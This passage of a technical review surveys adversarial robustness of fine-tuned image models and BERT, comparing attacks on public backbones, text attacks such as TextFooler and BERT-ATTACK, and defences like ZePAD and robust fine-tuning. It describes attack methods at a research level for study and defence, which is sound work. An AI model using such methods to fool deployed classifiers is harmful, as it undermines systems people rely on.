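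$$\frac{4k + (d-k)}{d^2} = \frac{d+3k}{d^2}$$

and the condition for 99% accuracy becomes

$$\eta \ge 2.33\,\frac{\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}$$

The threshold is 2.33/√d both when no weights are updated (k = 0) and when all of them are (k = d). The two should match because doubling every weight doubles the sum without changing its sign, so the classifier gives the same answers and the same attacks succeed. For k between 0 and d, the threshold is up to 6% higher, the opposite of the claimed effect. The error appears in both the preprint and the published version by Li and colleagues, so the case for their conclusions rests entirely on the experiments.

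### Noise, blur and weather

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's resistance to ordinary image corruption. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, applied 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur and snow. They used a standard ResNet-50, two versions trained on ImageNet with methods meant to resist such corruption (ANT and DeepAug+), and Swin-Tiny, a transformer of similar size with standard training. They then fine-tuned each network fully on CIFAR-10, on COCO object detection and on ADE20K, a dataset for segmentation. Yamada and Otani report how much performance each model lost on corrupted images, in per cent:

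| Model | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 17.3 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 15.8 | 7.0 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAug+ | 9.1 | 6.7 | 21.8 | 21.4 |
| Swin-Tiny, standard | 15.1 | 7.3 | 18.1 | 15.3 |

On ImageNet, DeepAug+ cut the loss by almost half. This benefit disappeared after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where the standard ResNet-50 lost the least. Some of the benefit remained in detection and segmentation, where DeepAug+ cut the loss by 18% and 12%, respectively.

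Freezing the backbone preserved more robustness than fine-tuning it. In detection with a frozen backbone, the average performance loss under noise, blur, weather and digital corruption was about 30% for the standard network and 18% for DeepAug+, or roughly 40% less. However, detectors with frozen backbones usually perform worse on clean images.

Swin-Tiny kept its advantage best in detection and segmentation. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but cannot change the architecture. But they compared only one transformer design with ResNet, and their explanation doesn't fit the CIFAR-10 results, where Swin-Tiny lost the most.

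A model can lose a smaller percentage of its score on corrupted images and still perform worse on them, so comparing fine-tuning methods requires the scores as well as the percentages. Yamada and Otani added artificial corruption to the images during fine-tuning, using a method called PRIME. In detection, the loss fell from 22.3% to 21.2%, but the score on corrupted images also fell, from 28.3 to 24.8, because the score on clean images had dropped by five points. In segmentation, PRIME raised the score on corrupted images from 28.6 to 30.6 without lowering the score on clean ones.

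The same caution applies to adversarially trained ResNet-50s. After fine-tuning for detection, the network trained at ε = 5 lost 20.8% under corruption, compared with 26.5% for the standard network. But it started from a lower clean score, and Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help here. None of these experiments tested the models against adversarial attacks.

### Attacks prepared on a public backbone

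If a fine-tuned model's backbone is public, attackers can exploit weaknesses inherited from it even when the fine-tuned weights are secret. They can search for changes to an image that greatly alter the backbone's features, without knowing the output layer or the new task. A shift that large will affect the output of most output layers. Full fine-tuning alters the backbone, but often too little to stop the attack. Text models can also inherit weaknesses from public checkpoints.

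*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) argued that a fine-tuned model's outputs are roughly weighted sums of the pretrained model's outputs, so a change to the input that misleads one will probably mislead the other. In 2022, Ban and Dong developed an attack of this kind called pretrained adversarial perturbations (PAP). Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, describe PAP as effective without access to the pretraining data or the new task's data.

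Later attacks differ mainly in what they assume and what they aim for:

- *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which produces a single pattern or patch for images from many datasets.
- *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) assumes that the attacker also has the particular images to be altered and can send queries to the fine-tuned model.
- *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model gives the specific wrong label that the attacker wanted.

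The attacker needs the right kind of backbone. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* found that image changes computed on vision transformers rarely fooled ResNets, and vice versa. But hiding the backbone's name is weak protection, because many developers use the same few checkpoints and an attacker can try each one.

### Defending a model built on a public backbone

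Developers usually can't change how someone else pretrained the backbone, but they do control the fine-tuning. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) starts from this assumption. Its method, Gen-AF, became a standard baseline for later defences, including ZePAD (Lei and colleagues, 2026).

ZePAD combines three backbones, each with its own output layers. Two are public backbones from different pretraining methods, which the developer fine-tunes adversarially. The developer trains the third on clean local data. For each image, the system weights the three answers by confidence. If m is the highest class probability that a branch gives, its weight is proportional to

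$$c = m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

A branch with m = 0.9 has c = 2.99 and a branch with m = 0.5 has c = 0.5, so the first counts about six times as much. Lei and colleagues expect the clean branch to be more confident on unaltered images and the other two to be more confident on attacked ones.

They tested this against AdvEncoder at 10/255, using ResNet-18 backbones from 11 pretraining methods, 10 of which usually don't use labels. The averages below are for backbones pretrained on ImageNet. STL10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, and GTSRB contains traffic signs.

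| New task | Clean, undefended | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.7% | 93.2% | 14.9% | 73.4% |
| STL10 | 63.7% | 80.6% | 36.0% | 71.0% |
| GTSRB | 70.1% | 94.3% | 14.2% | 70.1% |
| SVHN | 65.2% | 94.4% | 12.8% | 85.8% |

ZePAD was also more accurate than Gen-AF under Ban and Dong's attack. With a backbone from SimCLR, a contrastive pretraining method, ZePAD's accuracy on STL10 was 72.1% under that attack and 82.1% on clean images, compared with 65.5% and 68.7% for Gen-AF.

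We can learn little about the defence itself from the large gains in clean accuracy, because the undefended models are weak and ZePAD includes an extra network trained on the new task. In one test on animal photographs, removing that network lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the undefended model's 85.0%. The comparison with Gen-AF is also unclear. Lei and colleagues write that Gen-AF reduced clean accuracy on STL10 from 82.0% to 68.7%, but in their main results the undefended SimCLR backbone reaches only 66.1% on that task.

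One round of adversarial fine-tuning can work for several tasks, though not equally well. With backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave 73.2% accuracy under attack on STL10, the same as fine-tuning on STL10 itself. On SVHN, it gave 59.5%, compared with 87.0% after fine-tuning on SVHN.

These accuracies apply to an attacker who prepares one pattern on the public backbone. In the test on animal photographs, combining the three backbones without adversarial tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, so part of the protection comes from using networks that the attacker did not target. An attacker who obtains all three can search for changes that fool the combined system. To claim robustness against that attacker, a developer should run PGD and AutoAttack on the whole system, including the confidence weighting.

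## Adversarial training on the new image task

Robust fine-tuning is adversarial training on the downstream task, starting from a pretrained model. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it directly trains the model to resist attacks on the new images, but it takes much more computation. A standard ResNet-50 can also fail to learn the new task at all when every training image is attacked. Researchers disagree about whether the starting model must already be robust. For ResNet-50, the evidence clearly favours a robust checkpoint, though some newer networks do very well without one.

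### Adversarial pretraining in 2019

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, combined robust pretraining with robust fine-tuning. They shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and adversarially trained a wide ResNet on them. They then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network for five epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. These are the accuracies in per cent, with 20-step PGD attacks at 8/255:

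| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Pretraining raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 points on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had badly overfitted, reaching 100% robust accuracy on its training images, so pretraining on a large set of other photographs helped. Those photographs didn't need to show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. In a smaller network, removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by only about one point.

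Hendrycks and colleagues found no substantial benefit from ordinary pretraining, or from adversarial pretraining with attacks that aimed at particular wrong classes. After adversarial pretraining with untargeted attacks, adversarially training only the output layer gave 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than adversarially training the whole network from scratch.

A later test with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts lowered the 57.4% accuracy to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. The 45.8% baseline was not tested against this stronger attack, which could only have lowered it, so pretraining probably still helps.

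### What an attack at every update costs

PGD with K steps takes K forward and backward passes through the network to alter a batch of images, and the weight update takes one more. With the usual ten steps, each batch takes 11 passes instead of one, so robust fine-tuning takes roughly ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed the training of Swin-Base, a larger relative of Swin-Tiny, with and without a seven-step attack. Forty epochs of full fine-tuning on Caltech-256 took 2.26 hours without the attack and 13.5 hours with it. Linear probing took 0.71 hours without the attack and 11.98 hours with it. Freezing the backbone therefore saves little time in adversarial training, because computing the attack still requires backpropagating through the whole network to the pixels.

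### The classic and TRADES losses

Let x′ be the altered version of an image x, and let p(x) be the class probabilities that the model computes for x. The classic adversarial training loss is the cross-entropy on the altered image alone, CE(p(x′), y). TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, has one term for accuracy on the unaltered image and another for consistency under attack:

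$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the weight given to consistency. With β = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning.

If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 80% on the original image and 50% on the altered one, the classic loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. TRADES adds −ln 0.8 = 0.22 to β times the divergence, which is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19, so its loss is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.38 with β = 6. The divergence doesn't depend on the label, so only the first term penalizes a model that gives both images the same wrong probabilities. TRADES needs more memory because usual implementations store the results of two forward passes.

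### The case for a robust starting model

Andong Hua and colleagues argue in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* that a robust starting model is necessary. They adapted standard and robust ImageNet versions of Swin-Base and ViT-Base by each of six methods, using seven-step attacks at 8/255 during training. The table gives some of the Swin-Base results as percentage robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, with percentage clean accuracy in brackets.

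| Method | CIFAR-10, standard start | CIFAR-10, robust start | Caltech-256, standard start | Caltech-256, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 51.8 (87.5) | 59.1 (93.0) | 34.8 (62.7) | 49.1 (77.4) |
| BitFit | 35.0 (62.3) | 56.9 (90.3) | 1.4 (1.4) | 52.4 (79.5) |
| Linear probing | 1.6 (42.1) | 37.3 (84.2) | 0.6 (25.9) | 54.5 (81.8) |

Starting from the robust checkpoint did better than starting from the standard one in every combination of model, method and dataset. For methods that train few weights, the choice of checkpoint often determined whether the model was usable, since such methods can't do much to repair unstable features. But calling a robust start "necessary" is too strong for full fine-tuning. With ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, it reached 51.6% robust accuracy from the robust checkpoint and 50.5% from the standard one.

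Hua and colleagues also tried a ViT-Base from CLIP, a method that learns to match web images with their captions. CLIP's much larger pretraining dataset didn't make up for the model's lack of robustness. After full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, its robust accuracy was 5.3%, compared with 25.9% for the standard ImageNet version.

On Caltech-256, linear probing was the best method in the table for a robustly pretrained model. Most of its robustness came from pretraining. Training the output layer on clean images already gave 47.1% robust accuracy, and adversarial training of that layer raised this to 54.5%. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained features fitted the new images less well, and linear probing was much less robust than the best method.

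A developer can partly predict which case applies without adversarial training. Across five datasets, the better linear probing performed relative to full fine-tuning in clean accuracy under ordinary training, the better it performed relative to full fine-tuning in robust accuracy under adversarial training (r = 0.90). This correlation pairs every probed model with every fully fine-tuned one on the same dataset, so the data points reuse models and provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

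### Training the output layer first

The method that Hua and colleagues propose, robust linear initialisation, has two stages:

1. Freeze the robust backbone and train a new output layer on adversarial images.
2. Unfreeze the backbone and continue adversarial training on all the weights, usually with a lower learning rate than full fine-tuning would otherwise need.

With a random output layer, the first updates can damage the backbone's robust features before the output layer has learned to use them. The first stage is meant to prevent this. These are the results for Swin-Base, again with robust accuracy first and clean accuracy in brackets:

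| Dataset | Output layer only | Full fine-tuning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.3 (84.2) | 59.1 (93.0) | 60.9 (94.2) |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.5 (67.7) | 35.6 (74.4) | 37.4 (76.3) |
| Caltech-256 | 54.5 (81.8) | 49.1 (77.4) | 55.4 (83.8) |
| Birds | 24.6 (69.9) | 31.6 (70.8) | 32.0 (74.3) |
| Dogs | 45.5 (91.6) | 24.8 (65.9) | 45.6 (91.6) |

The two-stage method averaged 46.3% robust accuracy, compared with 40.0% for full fine-tuning alone. Two thirds of that gain came from Dogs, where the second stage added almost nothing to the first. The photographs in Dogs come from ImageNet, so the backbone had already learned to tell these breeds apart. The two-stage method beat the better of the two single-stage methods on each dataset by only 0.1 to 1.8 points of robust accuracy. Its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know in advance which single stage would do better.

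The first stage needs less computation if it trains the initial output layer on clean images instead of adversarial ones. When Hua and colleagues did this, the final robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points lower on Caltech-256.

They also compared their results with two earlier methods for ResNet-50. TWINS runs a second copy of the network that keeps the normalisation statistics from pretraining, and AutoLoRa learns from clean images through a separate LoRA branch. TWINS averaged 36.4% robust accuracy over the same five datasets, and AutoLoRa averaged 39.3%. But Swin-Base already reached 40.0% with plain robust fine-tuning, so some of the lead over these methods comes from using a larger and newer network.

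### Forty backbones compared

In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) tested 40 pretrained backbones, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50, on six datasets with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. They adapted every backbone by full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and training only the output layer for 50 epochs. They ran each method with the classic loss and again with TRADES at β = 1, using ten-step ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 both times.

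They then measured accuracy on unaltered images, under attacks in three different norms, and under common corruptions such as blur and snow. The sum score is the total of a model's accuracies across the six datasets and these five conditions, so a perfect model would score 30. The best model after 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt-Base with standard pretraining and the TRADES loss, scored 19.79, an average accuracy of 66%. The highest score after 5 epochs was 7.73, or 26%. The longer training therefore gave more than two and a half times the score. The paper describes 19.79 as 61% higher than 7.73, but 61% is how much lower 7.73 is than 19.79.

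Heuillet and colleagues based their main ranking on the Borda score, which gives a model one point for every place it finishes above last on each of the 30 accuracies. Robust checkpoints took the first four places after 5 epochs, with a robust ResNet-50 second, and the first eight when only the output layer was trainable. After 50 epochs, the standard ConvNeXt-Base led, and the best robust checkpoint came ninth.

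The rankings for limited training are less informative than they look, because models with low accuracy could still rank high. Batches held about 1,000 images, so five epochs meant 5 to 35 weight updates, depending on the dataset. The robust ResNet-50 that came second had an average accuracy of 22%. In the output-layer test, an EfficientNet-B0 came ninth of 80 with an average accuracy of about 3%. A model that gives every image the same label can rank this high because no attack changes its output, so it outranks models whose accuracy under attack is zero.

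Comparing standard and robust versions of the same architecture is more useful. All the models in this table were pretrained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, and each figure is the sum score with the better of the two losses.

| Architecture | 5 epochs, standard | 5 epochs, robust | Output layer, standard | Output layer, robust | 50 epochs, standard | 50 epochs, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
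| ResNet-50 | 3.26 | 6.60 | 3.47 | 6.19 | 8.87 | 11.79 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 5.52 | 7.73 | 4.37 | 7.57 | 15.60 | 14.71 |
| DeiT-Small (transformer) | 5.39 | 3.80 | 2.97 | 9.13 | 8.40 | 13.21 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 6.42 | 3.35 | 5.60 | 3.39 | 16.42 | 16.63 |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 4.17 | 2.86 | 4.34 | 1.74 | 12.50 | 9.28 |

The robust ResNet-50 beat the standard one under all three procedures, even after 50 epochs. Contrary to the general pattern in the rankings, the robust versions of the two largest networks did worse than the standard ones with limited training. Heuillet and colleagues tuned each configuration for the same amount of computing time, so large networks got fewer trials, which may have made their results noisier.

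After 50 epochs, the standard and robust versions of ConvNeXt-Base performed almost equally well. The version that ranked first overall had standard pretraining on a larger ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and no robust checkpoint in the study was pretrained on that much data. Larger pretraining datasets therefore probably explain more of the standard checkpoints' lead after long training than any disadvantage of robust pretraining does.

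The robust accuracies may also be somewhat too high, because Heuillet and colleagues seem to have used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks on each image.

### Choosing between the losses

TRADES did better than the classic loss on average, especially for large networks and for convolutional ones. The robust ResNet-50 was an exception, scoring 11.79 with the classic loss and 9.83 with TRADES after 50 epochs.

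Heuillet and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a robust checkpoint with a different loss from the one used in pretraining, because the best robust configuration did this on five of the six datasets. But all their robust checkpoints came from classic adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, which tended to do better anyway. They put the probability of getting such a result by chance at 4.1%, but the probability of at least five heads in six coin tosses is 11%. A developer can try both losses.

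### Why standard checkpoints fail

Ngnawé and colleagues studied how robust fine-tuning fails when it starts from a standard checkpoint. With Swin-Base and ViT-Base on five datasets, training against attacks of only 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255, the drop was at least 10 points on every dataset, and some models learned almost nothing.

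The failing models started learning very late. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, it passed 5% only around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Cars, and after more than 30 of the 50 epochs on Aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy (correlation above 0.9). The correlation alone doesn't prove that the delay causes the failure, since a difficult task could cause both.

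For Swin-Base on Cars, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss but raised the adversarial loss, so the two objectives conflicted at the start. This conflict may explain why robust fine-tuning made little progress on either loss for about 20 epochs.

### Raising ε gradually

The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose is to let the model learn the task first and then increase the attack slowly. If εₘ is the target budget, the budget at epoch t is

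$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \epsilon_m\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] \epsilon_m & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They used T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 in a run of 50 epochs. With a target of 4/255, the budget at epoch 22 is therefore 10/25 of the target, or 1.6/255.

The table gives their results, in per cent, for ResNet-50 at 4/255 under PGD with automatic step sizes. The last column is for a robust ResNet-50 with ε fixed at the target.

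| Dataset | Clean, fixed ε | Clean, gradual ε | Robust, fixed ε | Robust, gradual ε | Robust, robust checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 4.2 | 70.0 | 2.9 | 19.3 | 45.8 |
| Aircraft | 8.4 | 53.1 | 2.9 | 11.1 | 41.8 |
| Birds | 49.2 | 70.1 | 19.4 | 19.6 | – |
| Dogs | 57.1 | 69.1 | 19.8 | 15.9 | – |
| Caltech-256 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 48.8 |

The schedule produced working classifiers on Cars and Aircraft, where training with the fixed budget had failed. On Caltech-256 and Dogs, where the fixed budget had worked reasonably well, the schedule raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. It also raised expected robustness (the average accuracy over all budgets up to the target) on all five datasets, mainly through higher clean accuracy.

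The schedule doesn't make a standard ResNet-50 a good substitute for a robust one. On Aircraft, the robust checkpoint had higher robust accuracy (41.8% against 11.1%) and higher clean accuracy (63.1% against 53.1%) than the standard one. Using the schedule on the robust checkpoint raised its clean accuracy to 66.5% but lowered its robust accuracy to 36.2%.

Results with other architectures weaken the claim that robust pretraining is necessary. On Cars, a ConvNeXt-Base pretrained with CLIP reached only 2.8% clean and 1.6% robust accuracy with a fixed ε. With the ε schedule, it reached 90.9% and 74.1%, beating the 86.1% and 68.4% of a robustly pretrained ConvNeXt-Base trained with a fixed ε. Hua and colleagues found CLIP a poor starting point, but they used a fixed ε and a different architecture. On Aircraft and Caltech-256, the robustly pretrained ConvNeXt-Base still had higher robust accuracy,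 by 11 and 14 points.

The timing of the increase matters a lot. Ngnawé and colleagues tried several schedules for Swin-Base on Cars at 4/255:

| ε starts to rise (epoch) | ε reaches the target (epoch) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ε from the start | – | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
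| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

Raising the attack budget ε from zero to its full value in one step at epoch 12 broke the model, and it didn't recover. When the rise started late, the model had too little time to become robust. In this test, raising ε gradually from epoch 5 to epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy than the standard schedule, but 3.6 points less clean accuracy. Drawing ε at random for each epoch is a poor shortcut because large attacks can come early, and it often failed on the harder datasets.

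### Does the robustness itself transfer?

In *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2024) conclude instead that pretraining improves robustness by raising ordinary accuracy, and that robustness itself doesn't pass directly from the old task to the new one. They pretrained models with and without labels, fine-tuned them on 12 tasks with varying amounts of data, and measured robustness both under attack and with certificates.

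The idea is plausible because robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, so it can rise even if that share falls. With the gradual schedule, the share fell from 69% to 28% for the standard ResNet-50 on Cars, but clean accuracy rose enough to increase robust accuracy.

But higher clean accuracy can't explain the gains from robust pretraining. In Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, clean accuracy stayed at 87% while the share of correct answers that survived attack rose from 52% to 66%. On Aircraft, 66% of the robust ResNet-50's correct answers survived, compared with 21% for the standard ResNet-50 with the gradual schedule. Vaishnavi and colleagues' explanation therefore seems to fit standard checkpoints much better than robust ones.

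### Single-step attacks during training

Most of the time in robust fine-tuning goes to computing the attack, so a faster attack is the obvious way to speed it up. FGSM needs two passes per update, including the one that changes the weights, while seven-step PGD needs eight.

Training against a single-step attack risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist that attack but suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to stronger ones. When Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with FGSM at 8/255, it ended with almost no robust accuracy under PGD.

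Robust checkpoints avoided this problem at normal budgets. Zhao and Bagchi adapted robust versions of Swin-Base and ViT-Base to five datasets using full fine-tuning, linear probing, BitFit and Adapter. For Swin-Base, FGSM training took about a quarter as long as PGD training and gave slightly higher clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 0.39 points lower at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the average differences on the two datasets tested were at most half a point.

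FGSM's shorter training time is especially useful for the two-stage method, which trains adversarially twice. On Dogs at 4/255, using FGSM in both stages took 182 minutes and gave 64.6% robust accuracy. Using PGD in both took 749 minutes and gave the same accuracy. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 1.2 points lower with FGSM than with PGD.

FGSM training is riskier at larger perturbation budgets. With full fine-tuning, it began to overfit at 12/255, and at 16/255 its best robust accuracy was 10 points below PGD's. Linear probing with FGSM didn't collapse even at 32/255, probably because it can't change the backbone's features, but its gap to PGD widened.

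These experiments didn't include fine-tuning a ResNet or starting from a standard checkpoint. The reported figures are each run's peak accuracy on test images, which makes both methods look slightly better than they would in practice. A developer training a ResNet with FGSM should measure its accuracy under PGD on validation images after every epoch. If accuracy under PGD suddenly falls while accuracy under FGSM stays high, the model has overfitted, and the developer should go back to an earlier copy or switch to training with PGD.

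### Choosing by checkpoint, data and compute

A robust ResNet-50 is the best starting point if one is available. Full fine-tuning with the classic loss and a fixed ε is a sensible first run, followed by TRADES if time allows. If clean accuracy is too low after the first run, a gradual ε can recover some of it. The two-stage method is worth the extra training when ordinary linear probing on the new images does nearly as well as ordinary full fine-tuning.

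A developer who has only a standard checkpoint should train all the weights and raise ε gradually. A developer who doesn't need a ResNet should also consider a ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on a very large dataset. With the same schedule on Cars at ε = 4/255, a standard ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on the larger ImageNet reached 57.7% robust accuracy, three times that of the standard ResNet-50.

On small datasets, the number of updates matters as well as the number of epochs. A thousand images in batches of a thousand give only one update per epoch, so a meaningful comparison of checkpoints may require smaller batches or many more epochs. With only a few images per class, a robust backbone with an output layer trained on clean images can beat robust fine-tuning, as Shafahi and colleagues found on small subsets of CIFAR-100.

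That output layer, trained on clean images, is also the best option when there is no compute for attacks during training. Adversarially training only the output layer saves little time compared with adversarially training the whole network. With modest compute and a robust checkpoint, one can search for good settings with FGSM, then use PGD for the final training run and AutoAttack for the final test.

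## How easily fine-tuned BERT models are fooled

A ResNet pretrained on ImageNet is already a classifier, so a developer can attack it before and after transfer and compare the results. Pretrained BERT can't classify reviews as positive or negative until it is fine-tuned, so it has no earlier robust accuracy on that task for comparison.

Researchers have instead compared fine-tuned BERT with other architectures on the same task, compared BERT's features before and after fine-tuning, or compared one fine-tuned classifier with another built from it. Only the last comparison resembles the before-and-after comparison for ResNets, and it has the least evidence.

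### BERT and older networks under attack

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced the TextFooler attack and used it on BERT-base and two older kinds of network: a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words, and an LSTM, which reads one word at a time. The attack used each model's scores but not its weights. The table gives results, in per cent, on 1,000 test texts per task. MR consists of single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB of whole reviews.

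| Task | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked | Words changed | LSTM, clean | LSTM, attacked | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 80.7 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 89.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 96.0 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 91.3 | 3.8 | 18.6 |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 94.0 | 16.4 | 10.1 |

BERT was a little harder to fool than the LSTM on IMDB. The attack succeeded on 85% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly and on nearly all of those that the LSTM had, and it needed 1,134 queries per review for BERT compared with 666 for the LSTM. This advantage disappeared on SNLI, a task similar to MNLI but built from image captions. BERT's accuracy there fell from 89.4% to 4.0%, while that of ESIM, an older network for sentence pairs, fell from 86.5% to 5.1%.

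Most of the damage came from the choice of which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random positions, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News.

The next year, *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used a pretrained BERT to suggest the replacements. The attack leaves the original word visible to BERT, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would be just as likely to suggest "dog". It lowered BERT-base's accuracy to 11.4% on IMDB and 10.6% on AG News, slightly below TextFooler's results, and changed fewer words. On the fake news articles, which average 885 words, it lowered accuracy to 15.5% by changing about ten words per article.

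A larger model hardly helped. BERT-large kept 12.4% accuracy on IMDB and 8.2% on Yelp, compared with 11.4% and 5.1% for BERT-base.

Hauser and colleagues found that many of the edits made by both attacks change the meaning of the text, so these figures overstate how easily BERT is fooled. They are more useful for comparing models under the same attack than for estimating how often a careful attacker would succeed.

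BERT's small lead over older networks also appears in more recent tests. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, developed GAversary, an attack based on a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of edit lists for each text, such as "replace word 2 with 'apples'". In each round it favours the lists that bring the model closest to a wrong answer, combines pairs of them and adds new edits. They compared it with BAE and with A2T, an attack that uses the model's gradients to rank words. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

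| Model and task | Clean | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 84.2 | 36.5 | 59.8 | 19.5 |
| LSTM, MR | 77.9 | 25.0 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| BERT, AG News | 95.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| LSTM, AG News | 91.6 | 73.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |

GAversary was the strongest of the three attacks, but it changed about 21% of the words in the MR sentences given to BERT, compared with 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T. It also has no rule against swapping names, so it can replace one Australian city with another.

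TextFooler had cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 12.5% seven years before the newer attack left it at 73.2%, so the newer figure alone could make BERT seem fairly robust there. TextFooler changed more words, and its original version applied its similarity threshold loosely, so neither figure is a definitive measure of BERT's robustness. A newer attack isn't necessarily stronger, so a tester should run several.

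### Text from a new source

BERT's advantage over older networks is much larger on text from a different source than under adversarial attack. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained models on one source of text, then tested them on new text from that source and on text from another. Each cell in the table gives the two results in that order. The figures are accuracy for the review tasks and, for the two tasks that use STS-B data, the correlation between the model's similarity ratings and people's, multiplied by 100.

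| Training source | Other source | LSTM | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | 91.3 → 79.9 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews | 87.4 → 82.1 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Image captions | Video captions | 79.8 → 43.1 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| News headlines | Sentences from news | 69.9 → 25.4 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

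On captions, the LSTM lost nearly half its score, while BERT lost about two points. Some milder changes of source, such as moving from reviews of American restaurants to reviews of Japanese ones, made little difference to either model.

BERT-large was no better than BERT-base on text from new sources, and it did worse on the headlines test (63.6 compared with 69.9). RoBERTa did best, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that its larger and more varied pretraining data helped. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, though, because GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, was trained on about 840 billion tokens, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT.

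Pretrained models were also better at detecting texts very unlike their training data. Hendrycks and colleagues flagged any text that a film-review classifier labelled with low confidence, and set the threshold to catch 95% of unrelated texts. At that threshold, the method wrongly flagged 85% of ordinary reviews with the LSTM and 33% with BERT-base, and even the lower rate is too high for most uses.

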